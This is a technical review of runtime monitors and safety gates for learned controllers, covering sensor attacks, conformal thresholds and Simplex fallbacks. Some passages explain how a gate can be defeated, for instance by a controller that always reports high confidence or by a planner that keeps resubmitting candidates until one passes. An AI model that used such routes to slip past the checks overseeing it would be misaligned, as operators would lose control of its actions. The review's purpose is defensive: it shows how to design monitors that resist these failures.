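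Rober and colleagues compared their filter, GUARDIAN, with earlier ones on a plant with one state variable. When they doubled the measurement error, the condition of Dean and colleagues had no solution, and the filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues could guarantee only that the plant would stay within an enlarged set. GUARDIAN kept the plant within its original limits. But its guarantee depends on two numbers that the verification tool can't supply: the largest change an attacker can make to the image, and the network's ordinary error. Rober and colleagues propose to determine the second by calibration after training, so the proof depends partly on tests.

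### Random errors

Engineers often model sensor noise with a normal distribution, which sets no limit on the size of an error. Suppose the hall's thermometer has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C and its errors are independent. A reading will be more than 0.5 °C too low about 0.6% of the time, or nine times a day at one reading a minute. It will be more than 1.0 °C too low about once in seven years. Such errors do harm only if the hall is close to the threshold at the time, but no margin covers every possible error.

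A proof can therefore only bound the probability of a violation. In *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026) require the barrier condition to hold on average over the states the plant might be in, weighted by their probabilities. They replace that average with simpler bounds that a computer can evaluate quickly, and they tested the resulting filter in simulation.

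These probabilities are easy to get wrong. If a plant has 13 state variables and each has a 95% chance of lying within its range, the chance that all 13 do is 51% when the errors are independent. Real faults are also often correlated over time. A thermometer with a loose wire may give the same wrong reading for hours, so averaging more of its readings won't help.

### Why extra sensors are necessary

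A falsified reading has neither a known bound nor a known probability. Engineers sometimes hope that an anomaly alarm will limit the damage, because a reading that is too strange will set it off. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the estimation error can become while such an alarm stays silent. In its example, ordinary disturbances could cause an error of at most 1.22, but the bound was 19.37 if every sensor was false and the alarm stayed silent. In simulation, a robust barrier filter kept the plant in its safe set when its margin allowed for the larger error, but not when it allowed only for the smaller one.

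Such a large margin may leave the learned controller very little room. A more sensitive alarm reduces the margin but causes more false alarms. Stafström and colleagues also prove that no finite bound exists unless the plant tends to settle by itself. In the model of the server hall, nothing pulls the temperature back to a fixed value, so no margin protects the hall if its only thermometer gives false readings.

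With three independent thermometers, the monitor can tolerate one false reading. If they read 28.6, 28.6 and 26.0 °C and at most one is false, the hall must be at 28.6 °C. With only two thermometers, reading 28.6 and 26.0 °C, either could be the false one. If at least two of the three readings are accurate to within 0.5 °C, the middle one is too, so the 27.5 °C threshold still works despite ordinary measurement error.

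The general condition uses observability, meaning that the readings over a period of time, together with the known commands, determine the plant's state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) calls a plant $s$-sparse observable if it remains observable after the removal of any $s$ sensors. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) explains that, without noise, a monitor can recover the exact state despite $q$ false sensors if and only if the plant is $2q$-sparse observable.

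The number is $2q$ because the monitor doesn't know which sensors are false. Suppose two states differ only in what $2q$ of the sensors would show. If half of those sensors fit one state and half fit the other, the system could be in either state with only $q$ sensors false. The hall needs three thermometers to tolerate one false reading, because at least one must remain after any two are removed, and five to tolerate two. The thermometers have to be independent, since three that share a faulty power supply may all fail together.

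Two thermometers are still better than one, because the monitor can use the higher reading, which is safe as long as at least one thermometer is accurate. But a single false thermometer can then trigger the fallback whenever it reads high, and the hall loses the use of its learned controller. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) studies this problem for linear plants. If a linear plant is $s$-sparse observable and has $s$ false sensors, only a finite number of states can explain the readings, and a controller may be able to find a command that is safe in all of them. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) proves that its filter keeps a nonlinear plant safe in this case if such a command always exists, but notes that this is generally difficult to verify in advance. With $2s$-sparse observability, its guarantee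 doesn't need that condition.

### The requirement for a Simplex monitor

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a preprint by Al-Eryani (2026), applies these results to the Simplex switch. The plant is a model of a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load between cells, the areas that the network's antennas serve. Many of the measurements come from phones, which the operator doesn't control.

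The main theorem concerns a monitor that calls the fallback only after the plant has left a chosen trigger set, which in the hall would be the temperatures up to 28 °C. Such a monitor guarantees safety against $q$ false channels if and only if the plant is $2q$-sparse observable. The theorem needs this restriction on the monitor because one without it, like the monitor that uses the warmer thermometer's reading, can always ensure safety by intervening unnecessarily.

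The theorem also assumes noiseless measurements, no delay in switching, and a learned controller that can drive the plant into the dangerous states that false readings would hide. Too few sensors are inadequate with or without noise, but if the noise is normally distributed, even many sensors can't give certainty.

The printed proof has a small gap. It requires the trigger set to lie inside the recoverable set but doesn't allow for movement between readings. Allowing for that movement lowers the hall's threshold from 29 °C to 28 °C.

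Al-Eryani then weakens the requirement so that the monitor needs only enough of the state to determine whether the plant is within its limits. In a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, the monitor could tolerate one false channel if all six cells, or three of them, had load limits. It could tolerate two if only one cell had a limit, and three if the limit applied to the total load. Narrowing the safety limit helped in 92% of 24 randomly generated networks, but in none of four chain-shaped networks.

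Trusted channels can make a larger difference. Counters inside a base station measure traffic directly, so somebody who controls only phones can't forge their readings. With six phone channels and three such counters on the same ring, the monitor can tolerate two false channels if any of the nine might be false. If only the phone channels might be false, it can tolerate all six, because the three counters determine the state by themselves. With two counters, it could tolerate only one false channel in either case, so trusting the counters helps only when they are sufficient by themselves. Most of the preprint's experiments use the two-counter network, which Al-Eryani acknowledges fails this design rule.

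The position of the counters matters too. With two neighbouring counters, the monitor can tolerate two false channels, but with two on opposite sides of the ring it can tolerate only one. The best positions depend on the network, so engineers have to calculate them.

For bounded noise, Al-Eryani proves that a monitor always preserves safety if it switches whenever any plausible state is outside the trigger set. The drawback is again unnecessary switching. With three thermometers accurate to 0.5 °C and at most one false, the plausible temperatures span at most 1.0 °C, so the learned controller is guaranteed to keep control at 27.0 °C or below. With two thermometers, the span has no limit, and a false reading can stop the learned controller at any time.

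Delay also matters because the monitor needs several successive readings to determine which states are plausible. In a noiseless simulation, a monitor of this kind kept the largest load deviation at 58% of the limit. When it did not project its estimate forward to the present, the deviation reached 18.5 times the limit.

The counts of tolerable channels come from a simplified linear model and shouldn't be read as figures for real networks. They are also sensitive to small errors. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to simulated data, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated count from one to three, although the true count was still one. The exact test treats two states as distinguishable however small the difference in their readings. Requiring a minimum difference restored the correct count.

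### States that look alike

Sparse observability gives a yes-or-no answer, but two states often produce readings that are similar rather than identical. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a preprint from September 2026, prove a limit that applies to every monitor in this situation. Take a command that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the probability that the monitor permits it in the unsafe case and $\beta$ the probability that it refuses it in the safe case. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the readings in the two states, which is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if a monitor can always tell them apart. Then

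$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

The proof starts from the safe case, where the monitor permits the command with probability $1-\beta$. Its decision depends only on the readings (and perhaps a random choice), so the probability $\bar\alpha$ that it permits the command in the unsafe case must be at least $1-\beta-\delta$, which gives the inequality.

Suppose the hall's two thermometers read 26.0 and 28.6 °C, and either reading could be false. Turning the cooling off for the next minute is acceptable if the hall is at 26.0 °C but not if it is at 28.6 °C. The readings are the same whichever temperature is correct, so $\delta = 0$. A monitor that permits turning the cooling off 95% of the time at 26.0 °C therefore also permits it 95% of the time at 28.6 °C.

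Ordinary sensor noise causes a milder version of the problem. Zero cooling is acceptable at 28.0 °C and unacceptable at 28.5 °C. If one thermometer has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, $\delta$ is about 0.38. A monitor that accepts zero cooling at most 1% of the time at 28.5 °C must then refuse it at least 61% of the time at 28.0 °C, where it is harmless. Averaging 16 independent readings raises $\delta$ to 0.95 and lowers that minimum to about 4%.

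Wan and colleagues describe three ways that a plant with poor sensors can still run safely, consistent with the theorem. A proof made before operation may show that the plant can never reach the dangerous state. The monitor may find a command that is safe in every plausible state, such as a cooling level of 0.4 in the example with two thermometers. If no such command exists, the fallback can take over. For example, a robot that can't tell whether an obstacle is on its left or its right has to stop, and stopping has to be safe in both cases.

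The ordinary Simplex architecture is the special case in which only one state is plausible. As the sensors get worse, the set of plausible states grows and fewer commands are safe in all of them. If the set always contains the true state, poor sensors make the envelope more restrictive but not less safe. Wan and colleagues note that control theorists already had a similar result for indistinguishable states, and claim only the probabilistic version as new. Their other main theorem concerns replacing the learned controller without a new safety proof.

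### Shared sensors and authenticated readings

False readings that reach only the learned controller can't break the safety guarantee, because the proof holds whatever that controller does. The guarantee does depend on the monitor's readings. Engineers may want to use the same sensors for the controller and the monitor to save money, and the proof still holds as long as those sensors meet its assumptions.

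A single sensor fault can cause a bad command and also hide its result from the monitor. Suppose the hall's only thermometer sticks at 25 °C, and the learned controller turns off the cooling to save electricity. The hall passes 32 °C after seven minutes, but the monitor still receives a reading of 25 °C. If the monitor had a separate thermometer, the fallback would start in time.

Agreement between components is weak evidence if they all use the same measurements. Al-Eryani simulated a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports matched. When one agent gave a wrong report, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When false measurements misled the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network went far outside its limits. The learned controller's own confidence is also weak evidence. Wan and colleagues point out that if a monitor skips its check whenever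 the controller reports high confidence, a bad controller that always reports high confidence is never checked.

A digital signature can establish which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reading is correct. A thermometer directly under a cold-air outlet will send correctly signed readings that are several degrees too low for the rest of the hall. Trusted channels therefore need content that an attacker can't influence, which is a stronger requirement than a secure connection. Al-Eryani also considers channels that an attacker can partly influence, such as an average that a base station computes honestly from phone reports. If engineers can bound how far an attacker could shift such an average, they can treat the influence as extra noise.

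Accurate readings aren't always enough either. Al-Eryani simulated devices that put real extra load on one cell and reported it truthfully. The monitor received the correct state throughout and switched to the fallback when it should. The fallback kept the network within its limits with two extra sessions per control period, but not with five.

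## Statistical evidence for rejecting uncertain actions

Every proof so far assumes something about the plant or its sensors, and an assumption can fail while every reading is still within its limits. Engineers therefore sometimes add a gate that passes on a learned controller's command only if a score indicates that the input is familiar or the predicted outcome is reliable. Otherwise the system takes a more cautious action or calls the fallback. Google's data-center cooling controller has such a confidence filter. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that learned components in general report "unknown" when their uncertainty is too high, instead of presenting a guess as a fact.

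### Noise and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain because of noise or because of a lack of data. The servers' workload changes from minute to minute, so a controller can't predict the hall's next temperature exactly, even with ten years of records. The literature calls this aleatoric uncertainty. If the records contain no heat waves, a prediction for a heat wave could be wrong by any amount. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a few weeks of suitable records would reduce it.

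In conditions they have no data on, engineers can't measure the prediction error and allow a margin for it as they can for noise, so it makes more sense to stop relying on the prediction. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) therefore calls the fallback when the score for lack of data is high, and treats noise as part of the ordinary risk of running a power network.

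### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Training several networks on the same records, starting from different random weights, can show where data is lacking. Their predictions usually differ more where data is sparse. Suppose three networks predict the hall's temperature ten minutes ahead, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.4 °C. On an ordinary day they predict 27.9, 28.0 and 28.1 °C. In a heat wave they predict 26, 28 and 30 °C. The noise variance is 0.16 °C² in both cases, but the variance between the networks' predictions rises from 0.007 to 2.7 °C².

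Zhang's score generalizes this to whole probability distributions. If $P_1,\dots,P_B$ are the predicted distributions and $\bar P$ is their average, the score for lack of data is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} W_2^2(P_b,\bar P),$$

where $W_2$ is a distance between distributions. The score for noise is the average variance within each $P_b$. The predictions concern the controller's total future performance, including penalties for broken limits, rather than a single measurement. To get more predictions from each network, Zhang also switches off random parts of it and repeats the calculation, a technique called dropout.

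Disagreement is only indirect evidence, because networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake. Zhang adds a training term that rewards the networks for differing, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty directly from the distances between inputs. For a new input $x$, the variance is

$$s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x.$$

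Here $k$ measures how similar two inputs are, $K$ holds the similarities among the training inputs, $k_x$ holds their similarities to $x$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With one noiseless training example, a standard choice of $k$ gives $s^2 = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to that example and $\ell$ is a length scale that the engineer sets or fits. If $\ell$ is 2 °C, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 1 °C, 0.63 at 2 °C and almost 1 at 6 °C. The formula doesn't include the measured outcomes, so once the engineer has fixed $k$, the variance depends only on where the data lies, and poor predictions there don't raise it.

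Simpler scores do not use the prediction. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, a 2026 paper, checks whether the conditions that would follow from a recommended cooling action lie between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. It checks each quantity separately, so an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a high heat load with a low water flow, can pass. A nearest-neighbour score detects unusual combinations because it measures the distance to the closest training examples. However, Zhang warns that in data with very many dimensions, most points are about equally far apart, which can make distances less informative.

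For camera images, engineers can train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a score for how unfamiliar an image is. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes such scores as heuristics that correlate with faults but generally come with no guarantee.

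### Turning a score into a threshold

Conformal prediction uses past errors to choose a threshold with a stated error rate, whatever the quality of the prediction. The engineer collects $n$ errors on data that the model didn't use in training and sorts them. For a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

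Suppose the hall's actual temperature exceeded the one-minute prediction by these amounts on nine occasions, in °C:

−0.2, −0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the rank is 8 and the margin is 0.3 °C. If a command has a predicted result of 28.5 °C, the gate adds the margin to get 28.8 °C and accepts the command, because the fallback can still recover from 29.0 °C. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin is 0.6 °C and the gate rejects the same command. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rank is 10 but there are only nine past errors, so the gate has to reject every command. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 past errors, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

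This example counts only errors where the hall is warmer than predicted, because cooler than predicted is harmless. The more usual interval extends equally far in both directions, which *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) criticizes as potentially too conservative.

The next error will be at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, which follows from ranking the errors. If the nine old errors and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order, a condition called exchangeability, the new one is among the eight smallest with probability at least 80%. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes exchangeability as slightly weaker than requiring independent draws from one distribution.

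The probability is an average over all cases. If one day in ten is hot, a gate with 95% coverage could be right 99% of the time on ordinary days and only 59% on hot days. The probability also applies to a single prediction, so at one prediction a minute, a 5% miss rate means about 72 misses a day.

The same rule can calibrate a prediction of failure instead of a temperature. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to a robot that might spill a bottle. A learned model simulates each proposed series of movements, and the fallback takes over if the estimated probability of a spill reaches a calibrated threshold at any point. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines a prediction model, a nearest-neighbour classifier and conformal prediction to warn test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe, though only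 as a proof of concept.

### Feedback and changing conditions

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) notes that time series from dynamical systems easily violate exchangeability, and control loops produce such series. Successive errors resemble each other, so one large error often follows another. The controller's commands also determine which temperatures the hall reaches. If engineers calibrated the gate with the hall at 25 °C, and a retrained controller now runs it at 28 °C, the old errors may no longer be representative. The plant can also change. New servers that add 0.2 °C a minute would shift all nine errors in the example upward by 0.2 °C, leaving only six within the 0.3 °C margin instead of eight.

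Adaptive conformal inference responds by changing the margin during operation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give the standard rule as

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \gamma(\alpha - e_k),$$

where $e_k$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of the adjustment. The gate uses $\alpha_k$ in place of $\alpha$, so every miss widens the margin and every success narrows it slightly. Over a long enough time, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ even if the data isn't exchangeable.

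But the misses can come close together. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a night of 500 minutes without a miss raises $\alpha_k$ from 0.05 to 0.30. If conditions then get steadily worse, there can be up to 32 misses in a row before the rule reaches its widest margin, and the hall can overheat in four minutes.

Wu and colleagues also object that the rule responds the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. In their version, a miss that breaks a limit counts as $1 + \beta c$ misses, where $c$ is the severity on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a chosen weight. With $\beta = 20$, a violation of severity 0.5 counts as 11 misses. They prove bounds on the long-run frequency and average cost of violations, and in their experiments both quantities were substantially lower than under the standard rule. Their version suits plants that can tolerate occasional violations, because the strongest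 corrections come only after a limit has been broken.

### Gates on buildings and power networks

Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, used a detailed simulation of a five-zone office in three cities to test a system that rejects uncertain actions. The system generates many possible sequences of heating and cooling settings and discards any whose first action has too high a Gaussian-process variance. It also penalizes uncertainty in the sequences that remain, and switches to a default controller if there are none. The researchers set the variance threshold by comparing the model's confidence with its actual errors on historical data.

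The system had 12.07% fewer comfort violations on average than earlier controllers that learned a building model, with similar energy use. It needed seven days of training data instead of hundreds. This is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't isolate the gate's effect because the prediction model was also different.

A takeover rule for comfort can also work without estimating uncertainty. In *One Agent per Zone* (2026), a safety rule takes control whenever a zone is more than 2 °C outside its comfort band, which happened in about 4.4% of decisions. The rule needs no calibration, but it acts only after the zone has left the band, which would be too late for a hard safety limit.

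Zhang's power-network study shows the drawbacks of a gate more clearly. The larger of its two simulated networks has 907 connection points and a learned controller that sets 286 values at once. The fallback solves an optimization problem to minimize the current operating cost within the network's modelled limits. To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller and sorted them by disagreement score. With a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the 10th percentile of their scores, so the gate would miss about one in ten of these states.

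| Tolerated misses in calibration | Test episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The gate removed most of the extra cost from broken limits, but it did so by taking the learned controller out of 75.8% of episodes. That figure includes both necessary and unnecessary handovers, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. An operator would still have to ask whether a learned controller that runs in about a quarter of such episodes is worth having.

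Zhang also simulated attackers who falsified sensor readings, and the disagreement score generally rose as the attacks got stronger. These attackers were trying to make the controller perform badly, but not to keep the score low. Attackers who tried to do both would be a harder test.

Zhang had to calibrate each trained model separately because the raw scores of independently trained ensembles aren't comparable. Unlike a state-based envelope, the gate therefore needs recalibrating each time the model is retrained.

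### From an alarm to a possible recovery

An alarm helps only if the plant can still recover. If the hall is at 30.0 °C with the cooling off when the gate raises an alarm, the fallback starts too late. Zhang's fallback has a related weakness. It stays within the modelled limits at the current step but doesn't plan ahead, so it could drain a battery that the network will need in the evening.

Sinha and colleagues solve this by planning the recovery before any alarm occurs. They consider vehicles that estimate their position with a camera and a neural network and can lose this information at any time, for example when it starts to rain. Their recovery set contains states in which the vehicle can stay safe using only its remaining sensors. For a drone, these could be the states in which it has landed in a field.

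At each step, the planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command. The fallback plan must keep the vehicle within its limits and end in the recovery set, despite any allowed disturbance and any estimation error up to a chosen bound. It can't rely on future camera estimates. If the alarm sounds at the next step, the rest of the stored fallback plan is still valid, much like the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex.

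This changes how the vehicle behaves even when nothing has gone wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip where it couldn't safely land, such as a busy road. The planner slowed the drone and kept a landing site available on the near side until it found a safe plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looked for a landing site only after its camera failed had to land in the strip.

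The proof also requires an alarm no later than the first time step at which the estimation error exceeds its bound. Observations within a run depend on each other, so Sinha and colleagues take only one score from each run, at the moment of the first fault. These scores are independent if the runs are. With 49 recorded faults and a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$, the alarm sounds whenever the current score is at least as high as the fifth-lowest fault score. If $N$ is the number of recorded faults, they prove that

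$$P(\text{missed fault}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between fault conditions in calibration and in operation. A bad score causes more false alarms but doesn't weaken this bound. A change in conditions does weaken it, and Sinha and colleagues note that they can't put a tight limit on TV without further assumptions. It is zero if the mix of environments stays the same and they collect the calibration data with the same planner, using a perfect fault detector.

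The method was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then deployed in mixed weather that included rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. Of the 1,000 runs, 100 were used for calibration and 900 for testing. The rate of missed faults stayed within the bound at every tolerance, and false alarms were close to zero even when the bound was as low as 5%. With a 10% bound, no run broke the limits.

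A false alarm here means a stop in a run with no vision fault. Over 80% of the runs the system stopped would otherwise have failed, so the aircraft would have been fine without the stop in fewer than a fifth of them. The system also can't return to normal control after an alarm.

These are good results for so few calibration runs, but the method needs examples of the failures it should detect. A useful alarm with a total risk of 1% requires at least 100 recorded faults, and one with a risk of one in a million requires about a million. Recording that many faults is feasible in a simulator but not on most real plants.

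### Repeated attempts to pass the gate

A learned planner often generates many candidate commands and uses the first one that passes. Wan and colleagues show that this can defeat a test that works well on each candidate separately. Suppose a test wrongly admits 5% of bad commands, and the planner submits $k$ bad commands whose test errors are independent. The probability that at least one passes is

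$$1 - (1-0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 candidates and about 92% for 50. If the errors aren't independent, the probability can be as low as 5% or as high as $0.05k$, up to a maximum of 100%. The planner doesn't have to be malicious, since simply trying again after a rejection is enough.

A stricter test can compensate for repeated attempts if the number of candidates has a fixed limit. For 50 candidates, a 0.1% error rate on each keeps the chance of at least one error at or below 5%. But no fixed rate above zero is low enough for a planner that can retry indefinitely.

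Wan and colleagues instead certify a whole set of commands before looking at the proposals. They call the set setwise sound if there is a known bound on the probability that it contains any bad command. In the hall, suppose the monitor estimates with 95% confidence that the temperature is between 28.1 and 28.6 °C. Every cooling level from 0.4 upward is acceptable at 28.6 °C and at lower temperatures, so the monitor can certify all of those levels. A bad command can then pass only if the temperature is outside the estimated range, which has a probability of at most 5% however many proposals the planner submits.

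They prove in their separation theorem that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the gate. The worst-case probability of executing a bad command, over all possible controllers, equals the probability that the certified set contains a bad command. Every executed command must come from the set, so the probability can't exceed this value, and a controller that knew the true state could reach it by picking a bad command whenever the set contained one.

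For a run of $T$ steps, the theorem gives

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ bounds the probability of a bad set at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the risk that the proof about the fallback fails. The bound holds for every controller, even if engineers replace it in the middle of a run. Wan and colleagues don't claim that setwise soundness is necessary for safety, because a plant may survive a command that the gate should have refused.

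The sum grows quickly. With one decision a minute, a total risk of 1% a day allows only about 0.0007% per decision. It is better to use temperature ranges that are all correct throughout the day with 99% probability, and to calculate the certified set from each range by ordinary arithmetic. The total risk is then 1% plus $\eta$. A thermometer with a known maximum error removes the 1%.

The theorem also requires that the fallback take over whenever a command is outside the certified set, and that the controller have no connection to the actuators that bypasses the gate. Unverified information from the controller can safely shrink the set but must not enlarge it. The theorem covers one gate on one path to the actuators, so a hall with separate gates for several cooling units would need further analysis.

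Conformal thresholds don't automatically meet the theorem's conditions. Wan and colleagues note that calibration on runs with one controller doesn't by itself give a guarantee for every other controller. A planner that searches for high-scoring commands may find those whose scores are wrong.

### Why familiarity is not safety

If a hall has often reached 31 °C with its cooling off, that state will look familiar because there is plenty of data about it, but the fallback can't recover from it. A hall at 15 °C may be in no danger of overheating even if that state is completely unfamiliar.

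Zhang found the same difference in the power network. The table compares how well each score detected unfamiliar episodes with how well it ranked those episodes by the harm that followed. Detection is the chance that an unfamiliar episode scores higher than an ordinary one. The false-alarm rate is measured at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar episodes. The correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

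| Score | Detection | False alarms | Correlation with lost performance | Correlation with broken limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.97–0.99 | 6–8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.98 | 6% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | 6% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.97 | 6% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.97 | 8% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

All five measures detected unfamiliar episodes about equally well, but only ensemble disagreement correlated much with harm, probably because it measures disagreement about future performance, while the others measure only how unusual the input is. Even its correlation of 0.61 leaves many harmful episodes with fairly low scores.

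A gate is most useful when added to a state-based envelope. It can only remove commands from the certified set, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The envelope keeps the plant recoverable, so the fallback can take over whenever the gate raises an alarm.

The veto can catch some failures of the envelope's assumptions. If new servers heat the hall by 1.2 °C a minute instead of 1.0, the hall will be 1.0 °C warmer than predicted after five minutes. A gate that compares predictions with readings could call the fallback while the hall is still at 26 °C, whereas the envelope's check would not call it until 29 °C. But if the fallback's compressor has worn out and now takes five minutes to start, the readings will look normal until the fallback is needed. A fallback called at 29 °C would then let the hall reach 34 °C.

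## Simulations and laboratory tests

Researchers have also tested envelopes around actual controllers, mostly in simulation and sometimes on laboratory hardware. An envelope fails a test if the plant breaks a limit. It can also do badly by overriding harmless commands, switching back and forth, or keeping the plant safe without letting it complete its task. Few studies measure all four of these problems.

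### A simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues ran the test closest to real infrastructure, on a small power grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. They simulated the grid on RTDS, a detailed real-time simulator that is standard in the power industry. A neural network controls the voltage from the solar panels, which must stay within 3% of 0.48 kV. They tested three set-ups: the panels alone with a connection to the main grid, the panels and generator without one, and all three sources without one.

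In ordinary operation, the network never triggered a switch to the fallback in 100 ten-second runs of each set-up. It brought the voltage close to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the set-up, while the fallback took 102 to 116 milliseconds. Switching permanently to the fallback would therefore make the grid take 40–50% longer to settle.

To trigger the envelope, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. In 100 runs with the panels alone, the fallback took over after 127.4 steps on average. Without the envelope, the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2 steps, only about 9 milliseconds later, so the envelope wasn't very conservative.

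They then searched for states in which the network gives bad commands. Starting from 100,000 states for each set-up, an algorithm shifted each state in the direction most likely to cause a mistake, and found a total of 19 bad states. When the network ran alone, it broke the voltage limit from all 19, but it never did so with the envelope on. The fallback stayed in control for an average of 7 to 19 steps, at most 0.6% of a ten-second run. The decision module had correct readings because the runs started in the bad states themselves, so the result doesn't cover falsified readings.

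The network also retrained while the fallback was in control. The retrained networks still failed from some of the 19 states when the fallback handed back control soonest, but from none when it handed back control later. The retraining had used these same states, so a new search might still find others from which the networks fail.

### A rover, an insulin pump and groups of aircraft

Phan and colleagues simulated a rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback braked to a stop, then drove in a random safe direction until the network could take over again. The envelope overrode the network in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the fallback controlled the rover for about 16 seconds in each of those 456. That adds up to roughly 5% of driving time across all 10,000 runs, if the other runs were as long as those in a separate test.

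That separate test measured how much retraining during the overrides had improved the network. It ran the network from 1,000 starting points without the envelope and ended a run as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

| Retraining updates | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
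| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The network got safer at every stage, but for a while it also got stuck more often. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had encountered. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the results are for only one obstacle field.

Phan and colleagues' simulated insulin pump is harder to control because no command can remove insulin from the body, so the fallback can only turn the pump off. They deliberately undertrained the network, which then proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. With the envelope and retraining on, the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. The retrained network proposed no unrecoverable doses in the 1,000 test runs, and its average score was 2.9 times as high as the undertrained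 network's. Most of that increase came from longer runs, since an unrecoverable dose ended a test. The score per time step rose by about a quarter.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s flying toward each other across a circle. For comparison, they took collision-avoidance networks designed for pairs of aircraft and adapted them to larger groups. Black-Box Simplex used the same networks to propose its backup plans and required the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart.

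| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks without the envelope | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much longer detours. The envelope reduced this excessive caution by letting the aircraft continue toward their destinations as long as a safe plan existed.

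Each row is a single scenario, so the table doesn't give a failure rate. Computing time could also be a problem. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds. The system makes a new decision every two seconds, so it would need a faster computer or several processors working in parallel.

They also simulated 12 robots crossing a circle. The decision module rejected the proposed command ten times, and every robot reached its target. The closest two robots came to each other was 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

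### Training with the envelope on

Phan and colleagues tested whether a network trained inside an envelope can run safely without it. They used a simulated inverted pendulum and two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. They trained each network for a million time steps with one of three responses to an unrecoverable command, then tested it without the envelope from 1,000 starting points. Each run ended at the first unrecoverable command or after 500 steps.

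| Response during training | Average test run, TRPO | Average test run, DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with the fallback's command | 15 steps | 15 steps |
| Replace it with a random recoverable command | 2 steps | 14 steps |
| Penalize it, then end the run safely | 500 steps | 500 steps |

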